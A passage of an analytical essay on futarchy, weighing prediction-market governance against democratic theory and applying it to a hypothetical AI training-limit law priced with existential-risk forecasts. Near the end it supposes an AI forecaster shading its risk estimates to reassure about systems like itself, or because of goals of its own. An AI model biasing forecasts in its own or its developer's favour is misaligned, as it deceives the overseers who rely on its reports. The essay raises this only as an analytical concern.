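The political theorist Hélène Landemore objects to treating votes as mere statements of preference. Her example in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2009) is the American election of 1800, which she describes as a choice between an agrarian and a commercial future. A farmer had an obvious interest in the first but might have thought that commerce would serve his children better, so his vote was partly a prediction. Landemore also imagines friends lost in a forest who vote on which way to walk. If they go the wrong way, they can blame only themselves, because they all accepted the method. People could not blame themselves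 in this way for a wrong forecast made by strangers.

Hanson has less respect for the public's judgement of facts. In surveys he cites, 47% of Americans agreed that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, and 52% agreed that astrology has some scientific truth. He thinks many people know what experts believe and disagree anyway. A majority's right to govern itself is a weak reason to base hospital policy on astrology. But few policy questions are purely factual, and if Cowen is right that values and beliefs can't be separated cleanly, voters who give up control over factual questions also give up some control over values.

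### Knowledge that poor people cannot afford to bet on

Hanson answers the worry about wealth by saying that the rich have more influence in every known political system, and that a country that dislikes this can tax them more. He expects them to have less influence in futarchy than in other systems, unless they also have more information, because uninformed bettors lose money. A country could also cap stakes. Voters control W, so rich traders cannot change what policy is supposed to achieve.

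Consider a region that plans to close its village clinics and build one modern hospital. The region scores 0.60 on its health measure, and wealthy traders expect 0.66 after the change. People in the villages know that the road to the hospital floods every winter and that few households own a car, so the real result would be 0.56. The plan needs a price of at least 0.62 to pass. Suppose 10,000 villagers can spare $20 each, and 1,000 other traders stake $10,000 each, or as much as the cap allows. If the price is an average of traders' estimates weighted by their money, it comes out like this:

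| Cap on each person's stake | Villagers' share of the money | Price if the clinics close | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.658 | Close the clinics |
| $1,000 | 17% | 0.643 | Close the clinics |
| $100 | 67% | 0.593 | Keep the clinics |

Without a cap, the clinics close, and each villager who bet $20 against the plan wins about $6. The wealthy traders lose money, as Hanson says they should, but only after the closures. Control of W doesn't help either, because the health measure is sound and the traders are mistaken about a road. The $100 cap saves the clinics, but it would also have let the villagers decide the outcome even if they had been wrong. Lowering the cap makes the market more like a vote among the people who take part.

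Hanson could reply that the villagers don't need money, because a rich trader could visit, ask about the road and bet on what she learned. But if she sells until the price falls below 0.62, the clinics stay open and the exchange cancels her bets. If nobody else has asked, she earns most, between six and ten cents a contract, by stopping just above 0.62 and letting the clinics close. If many traders learned about the road, they would push the price below 0.62 and save the clinics, but none of them would earn anything for finding out. Deciding a few cases by lottery would sometimes pay them, with the drawbacks described earlier.

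Outsiders also have trouble seeing whose money set the price. For *Prediction Laundering* (2026), Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana observed Polymarket for four months and interviewed 27 people. They argue that the site presents a single percentage as the view of a crowd and hides how much of it comes from a few large traders. The study examines how people interpret prices and does not measure how often large traders make those prices wrong.

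An ordinary vote might not have saved the clinics. If the region has a million voters, the villagers are 1% of them, which is even less than their share of the money. A chance to tell everyone else about the road would help.

### Landemore's case for the crowd

Landemore (2009), in *Democratic Reason*, argues that a group's judgement depends on how able its members are and on how differently they think. Including more people usually adds ways of thinking. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which all but one of the jurors at first think the defendant is guilty of a stabbing. A juror who grew up in the slums points out that nobody uses a switchblade in the way the prosecution claims, and the jury reconsiders the case. He influences the jury because the others listen to him, whereas in a market he would have had only one small bet.

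Landemore also shows how voting can combine different ways of thinking without discussion. In her example, three voters judge sixteen types of presidential candidate. One looks only at social policy and is right about ten types. Another looks only at fiscal policy, and the third uses a mixture; each is right about fourteen. No two voters misjudge the same type, so the majority is right about all sixteen.

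Landemore admits she built the example to make the point. Majority rule amplifies mistakes that voters share, and the public's views on tariffs may be one such mistake. She thinks a liberal society is unlikely to combine such poor judgement with so little diversity.

If she is right, her argument is a stronger reply to rule by experts than Estlund's, because no smaller group could claim to know best. But her argument would favour the market if prices turned out to be more accurate than votes on the same policies, and the trials at Optimism and Uniswap did not make that comparison. Markets may also benefit from having traders who think differently from one another, although a market made up mostly of young men, like Kalshi's in 2024, loses some of that benefit.

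Discussing Hanson's proposal, Landemore says that it might be a good idea to let information markets make the predictions, and that she claims only that majority rule does this job today.

### A price without an explanation

In an assembly, a villager can mention the flooded road, and others can question her, check the records and suggest moving the hospital. Landemore thinks deliberation is better for working out a problem because people can discard bad arguments, whereas a vote counts good and bad judgements together. But deliberation takes time and seldom ends in agreement, and participants can give in to social pressure. She therefore wants groups to deliberate first and then vote. Ballots don't contain reasons either, but candidates have to give voters reasons to win their support.

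A market could replace the vote in that sequence, but it would not replace the discussion well. The villagers would learn that the price is 0.658 with the hospital and 0.60 without it, but not why. They could not tell whether traders had considered the road and decided it didn't matter, or had never heard of it. Hanson sees some benefit in this, because people can use prices without having to face facts that would spoil their comfortable illusions about politics.

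He also expects traders to explain themselves after they bet. If a trader persuades others that she is right, the price moves in her favour and she can sell at a profit. This gives her a reason to publish good arguments, but also to keep quiet until she has finished buying. A villager who only wants the clinic to stay open has no such reason to wait.

### Who answers for a disaster

Suppose the clinics close and people die because they can't reach the hospital. The traders broke no law and may be anonymous. The officials had to follow the market price. The legislators can say they defined health correctly and the traders made the mistake. The plan's proposer may already have collected a reward of $1 million, ten times Hanson's sample fee. Some traders lose money, but it goes to those who bet against them, not to the victims' families.

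Hanson's remedy for a bad decision is that traders should be able to reverse it through the same markets once they realise it was bad. This could reopen a clinic that was wrongly closed, but it gives nobody a duty to explain the mistake or compensate those it harmed. In Christiano's model, voters could remove the politicians who supervise the experts, but under futarchy they can remove only the people who wrote the welfare measure W, who may have done nothing wrong. A country using futarchy could hold back the proposer's reward for several years and require a public inquiry after a serious failure, but an inquiry could not make voters responsible for a decision they had no power to make.

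### Advisory, veto and binding roles

The simplest way to restore that power is to make the price advisory. Parliament sees the forecasts and votes, and its members have to defend the result. This meets Estlund's objection, because traders no longer decide policy. But it also lets ministers' hidden motives distort policy again, a problem that binding prices are meant to reduce. Hanson notes that governments often consult academic experts to justify policies they have already chosen. They could use prices the same way.

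Advisory prices can also put unwarranted pressure on politicians. *Price as Focal Point* argues that a public price gives donors, journalists and party leaders a number to organise around, whether or not it is accurate. After the June 2024 presidential debate, Trump's price on Polymarket rose by eleven cents, but four hours later it was only two cents above where it had started. A politician who acted on the initial rise would have been responding mostly to a temporary swing.

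Either traders or parliament could hold a veto. If traders could only block bills that parliament had passed, every new law would still need the support of elected members, though a rich industry could manipulate prices to protect the status quo. If parliament could block bills that traders had approved, its members would share responsibility for anything they let through. Traders would have to allow for the chance of a veto and for what it might reveal, but this should distort prices less than a purely advisory system would, provided vetoes are rare and members explain them.

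The second arrangement seems the best answer to the steelworker. She could ask her representative why he didn't stop the tariff cut, and he would have to defend "the price was higher" as a reason. Parliament could make prices binding for narrower decisions, such as stadiums, as long as it could take the power back, much as Britain's Treasury delegates interest rates to the Bank of England. But parliament might be too busy to examine what traders approve, and then its veto would not be a real check.

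### People who neither vote nor trade

All these arrangements assume that the people affected by a decision belong to the country that makes it. Suppose a country of 100 million people considers a geo-engineering programme with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 8 million, and nearly 99% of them would be foreigners. Children and people not yet born cannot vote in any country.

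In this case, an election is not clearly fairer than a market. Foreigners can't vote in the country's elections, but they might be allowed to trade, although the poorest would have as little influence as the villagers. Legislators could count foreigners in W, and at Hanson's tentative weight of 10%, the other 7.9 billion people would count as much as 790 million citizens. But those legislators would answer only to their own voters. Whatever weight they chose, the market price would not reflect the risk of extinction, because it leaves out the futures in which everyone dies. By Estlund's standard, a reasonable person abroad could reject the programme whether traders or voters approved it.

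Nobody can be held accountable afterwards, either, if no one survives to hold an inquiry, so the checks have to come first. A country could give a veto over the programme to parliament, to a forecasting panel that includes foreigners, and to the governments of other affected countries. People who disagree about the danger could accept that rule more easily than a decision based on a single market price. Its weakness is that inaction can also be dangerous. If the programme were the best protection against a worse climate disaster, any body with a veto could expose everyone to that disaster, and its members would need to answer for rejecting the programme as well as for approving it.

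## Putting an AI safety policy through the system

A government that used futarchy to regulate artificial intelligence would need an estimate of the risk of extinction. Prediction markets could not provide one, because nobody could collect on a bet that extinction would happen, so the government would have to rely on a panel of forecasters. Researchers have already asked several panels to estimate this risk. In the best-known case, AI experts gave an estimate about eight times as high as superforecasters did.

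### What the 2022 tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and covered 172 questions on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants revised their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for their written arguments. On questions about dates after 2030, the institute paid them by reciprocal scoring.

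The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Who forecast it | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
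| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI system could use many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

Most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do, not when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could replace human labour, or that AI had changed the world by a similar amount. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So agreeing on the date would have narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

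### Why discussion did not close the gap

Participants had four months to talk and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when no result could embarrass them. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

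The format may have contributed. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username. In total, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The experts' 3% may therefore partly reflect which experts agreed to take part and stayed.

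Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but one reader pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates by a lot.

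A government might want to trust whichever group has forecast better so far. The two groups have been about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. On the four questions about tests of AI systems that had resolved by mid-2025, the experts had given the actual results an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

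That is a weak reason to give the experts somewhat more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on extinction. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

### The 2026 panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the round held in May and June 2026, which asked about catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe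 by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

These figures use the 10% death threshold from 2022, so many of the disasters they cover would leave enough people alive to settle bets. A government could not use them as the chance of extinction. Another 2026 survey, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, used a much broader definition of catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Because of the broader definition, that result is not directly comparable with the 1% by 2030 that the institute's experts gave for rapid progress.

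The panel's short-run forecasts have often been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models together had solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

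In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

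Forecasters in a different survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts were close on four of five tests but 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, which measures hacking skills. The errors of the institute's panel still matter for policy. Its experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, so people who underestimate the speed of AI progress will probably underestimate the danger too.

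### A limit on training, step by step

A hypothetical law, N, caps the computing power companies may use to train new frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. It makes the country poorer, which lowers W by 1% if humanity survives, but it also halves the risk that AI causes extinction.

Legislators have already defined W and set its value at zero if humanity goes extinct. Traders price W at 0.600 under Q and 0.594 under N. Under futarchy's basic rule the law fails, however high the risk of extinction, because the prices don't reflect that risk.

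The government therefore asks a panel for the chance of survival under each option and multiplies:

expected W = P(survival) × market price

This follows from the definition of an average, since the futures without survivors add nothing. If r is the risk of extinction under Q, the risk under N is r ÷ 2.

| Risk under Q | Expected W under Q | Expected W under N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.970 × 0.600 = 0.582 | 0.985 × 0.594 = 0.585 | The law passes |
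| 0.4% | 0.996 × 0.600 = 0.598 | 0.998 × 0.594 = 0.593 | The law fails |

The two options are equally good when

(1 − r) × 0.600 = (1 − r ÷ 2) × 0.594

which simplifies to 0.006 = 0.303 × r, so r is about 2.0%. The AI experts of 2022 were above that figure and the superforecasters were well below it. The prices are the same in both rows of the table, so the panel's estimate alone decides whether the law passes.

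### Choosing the panel chooses the answer

A government that gave the two groups equal weight would average 3% and 0.38%, get 1.7%, and reject the law. It would pass the law if it gave the experts more than about 61% of the weight. The fifth of participants who did best at reciprocal scoring had lower estimates, with medians of 0.24% among the experts and 0.088% among the superforecasters, so the law would fail on either estimate. But choosing the most accurate members this way would not settle the matter. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may know each other.

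The panel also has to estimate how much the law would reduce the risk. Even if the risk is 3%, as the experts estimate, the law has to cut it by about a third to be worth its cost. If the law cut the risk by only a tenth, perhaps because companies moved their training abroad, it would pass only if the risk were above about 9%.

The date at which W ends matters just as much. If W covers the years to 2050, the panel should estimate extinction by 2050, which the experts put at 1.1% and the superforecasters at 0.03%, so the law fails with either group. If W runs to 2100, the experts' estimate rises to 3%, but counting extinction as zero then exaggerates the loss, because W would include the good years before it. At a discount rate of 3%, extinction fifty years from now would remove only about 22% of W's total weight. If all of the 3% risk lay fifty years away, it would lower expected W by as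 much as an immediate risk of about 0.65%, and the law would fail. Legislators who considered extinction worse than the loss of those discounted years would have to put that judgement into W.

Panelists must also be clear about what they are estimating. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting an error in how it had presented a question about what the panel itself would later conclude. A similar error in the survival estimate would carry over into the calculation.

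### A gap of three thousandths

At a 3% risk, N exceeds Q by only 0.003. Under Hanson's sample settings, with bids and asks one cent apart, N must exceed Q by 0.02 for a bill to pass. The training limit would meet that threshold only if the risk were above about 8.6%. Even a one-cent lead would require a risk above 5.3%.

If W is proportional to the square root of GDP, the law's 1% reduction in W corresponds to a permanent loss of about 2% of GDP, or $600 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. That loss would change the market price by only 0.6 cents. If the N price were 0.590 instead of 0.594, the law would fail even at the experts' 3%, because 0.985 × 0.590 is 0.581.

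That error would be cheap to cause. If a subsidised market maker's b is $10 million, an AI company could push the N price from 0.594 to 0.590 for about $68,000, provided nobody traded against it. If the law then failed, the exchange would return the money. Someone who pushed the price back up could expect to earn about $330. No analyst would study the law for that, so the price would be accurate only if people with strong interests on both sides were trading.

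The panel could avoid this problem by estimating the cost of the law directly, but then the market would have no role in the decision.

### When the panel's news reaches the traders

Adding the panel brings back the problem of hidden information. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and W among survivors would be 0.63 if it advances quickly and 0.57 if slowly. The panel will put the risk above 2% only if AI advances quickly. If trading starts before the panel reports, traders will expect the country to keep Q only when progress is slow, and will price Q at about 0.57. The N price will be at least 0.594, so the law could pass even if the panel then reported no risk.

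The remedy is to publish the panel's figure before trading starts and keep it fixed until trading ends. If an accident during the trading week changed the panel's view, the government would have to start the trading over.

A lottery would protect the prices from other hidden motives, but it is hard to justify here. If the law cuts the risk of extinction from 3% to 1.5%, a lottery that decided 5% of cases by coin toss would drop the law 2.5% of the time. That would add about 1 in 2,700 to the risk, or 3 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Deciding only 0.1% of cases by coin toss would still add 60,000 expected deaths.

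The government could let the lottery overturn only decisions to reject the limit, since parliament can lift a limit later but can't reverse an extinction. But when the law was about to pass, Q would have no chance of being chosen, so traders could distort its price without risking a loss.

### What AI incidents can show

The panel's forecasts of smaller disasters are more useful for a market. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Traders could bet on the number of such events under N and Q, as *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests for other dangers.

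But the two groups largely agree on how likely these events are, and disagree about how likely one is to lead to extinction. The experts' 2022 estimate for extinction by 2050, 1.1%, is about 1/56 of their estimate for a harmful event. The superforecasters' 0.03% is about 1/2,300 of theirs. These comparisons are rough, because the surveys were held four years apart with different participants, but they show that a market in incidents would give a good forecast of something the two groups already agree on.

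It might also miss the benefit of the law. Forecasters thought harmful events would most often come from cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. A cap on training new models leaves existing ones in use, so fraud and hacking might continue at much the same rate. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Traders could forecast that difference, but it would be weak evidence of whether the limit had halved the risk of extinction.

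The wording of a contract also needs care. The 2026 panel forecast when the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided the suspension did not count, because the models had already been released.

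### People who work at the laboratories

An engineer at an AI company may know months before anyone else that a new model can complete ten-hour tasks. If she bets on the date when AI reaches that level, she makes the price more accurate, as Hanson wants insiders to do. But she may also be able to influence the date, since her company decides when to release the model and submit it for testing. An exchange could make insiders trade under their own names and bar them from betting on dates they control.

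Suppose she learns that the model may be much more dangerous than outsiders think. She can't profit from this knowledge in the N and Q markets, because she couldn't collect any winnings if she were right about extinction. She could tell the panel, but she may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and reciprocal scoring rewards panelists for matching what the other group believes. To get this information, a government would need the power to inspect the company, or legal protection for employees who report what they know. It could introduce either without any markets.

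She may also have a financial reason to withhold what she knows. If she owns shares in the company, a training limit might cost her far more than she could win by betting honestly on its effects. Other traders can allow for a bias they know about, but they can do little about knowledge she keeps to herself.

### AI systems judging the danger of AI

A government might prefer a panel of AI forecasters, which are cheap and fast. By late 2026 they were very close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in another contest ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference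 that could easily be due to chance.

Judging the training limit requires a forecast of what would happen if the government adopted it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them in about 2025. The systems had improved by late 2026, but researchers still thought the best superforecasters were ahead.

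The institute is now testing whether AI can estimate causal effects in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay from there many times, so they can see what happens with and without the change. This lets them check forecasts about choices that nobody made in the original game, though the results may not carry over to AI policy.

AI forecasters have also underestimated AI, as human forecasters have. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among their failures. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help much, because the forecaster raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the implications.

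Using AI forecasters also creates conflicts of interest, because most are built on models from companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that a training limit would hurt. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, finds it worrying that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind these forecasts. If a developer biased its model to give 1.9% instead of 2.1%, the law would fail, and nobody could prove the figure wrong. The model might also lean towards reassuring answers about systems like itself, either because of its training or because it had goals of its own.

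Forecasting contests would not catch this, because a model could give unbiased forecasts on every question that resolves within months and be biased only on this one. An organiser could test for bias by giving a model pairs of invented laws that differ only in which company they would hurt. That could reveal favouritism towards the model's developer, but not a bias in favour of AI in general.

Companies that sell forecasts have interests too. FutureSearch, whose AI systems compete on Metaculus, also trades on Kalshi, where its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. A company that sat on the panel and held contracts in N or Q could profit by shifting the survival estimate. Taking the panel's median protects against one such company, but less so if several companies on the panel rely on the same underlying model.

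### Questions the system can answer

Markets are well suited to forecasting when AI will reach a given capability. These questions resolve clearly, often within a year or two, so people who keep underestimating progress lose money instead of just revising their next survey answer. Markets can also forecast incidents if the contract defines them precisely. They could forecast the costs of a safety law too, though a measure such as investment in AI companies or economic growth over two years would show those costs much more clearly than W.

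The system cannot check how likely extinction is without a law, or how much the law reduces that risk. It only multiplies the panel's estimates, and the panel's members disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

A safety law could make better use of the system if it depended on a test result. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. When they were asked to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups' median forecasts moved closer together, to 20.5% and 18%. Parliament could pass a training limit that takes effect only after such a result, and let traders forecast when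 that will happen. It would still have to decide, without a market, whether the result was dangerous enough to justify the limit.

### Who would use these forecasts

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten would like AI forecasters to tell him which strategies are most likely to reduce the risk of extinction, though he is unsure whether he could trust the answers. He thinks politicians are hard to persuade but that people who fund AI safety work would listen. Karger and colleagues see forecasting tournaments as a way to inform high-stakes debates, but accept that even skilled forecasters may do badly on rare or unprecedented events. Zhang and colleagues, who propose the worldwide forecasting system, say its main purpose is to make possible futures visible and open to discussion, not to intervene in them. A panel's forecast would not automatically decide a law under any of these positions.

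Harford's doubts go beyond accuracy. He cites the writer Carissa Véliz, who warns that predictions can be a way of controlling people. That concern applies to AI, where the companies that forecast the next breakthrough are also trying to bring it about. Harford also argues that experts and officials learn from working through a forecast together, and would miss this if they only looked up a number. Tetlock and others have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. The 2022 tournament counts somewhat against that argument, because the two sides disagreed about AI about as much after four months of joint work as they had before.

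A government may not need experts and superforecasters to agree on the risk, however. The 2022 participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the main dangers to humanity, and both groups gave AI the largest share. A parliament could use that answer to decide where to spend its next safety grant without knowing whether the risk was 3% or 0.38%. To decide on the training limit, though, it would have to choose between the two estimates.
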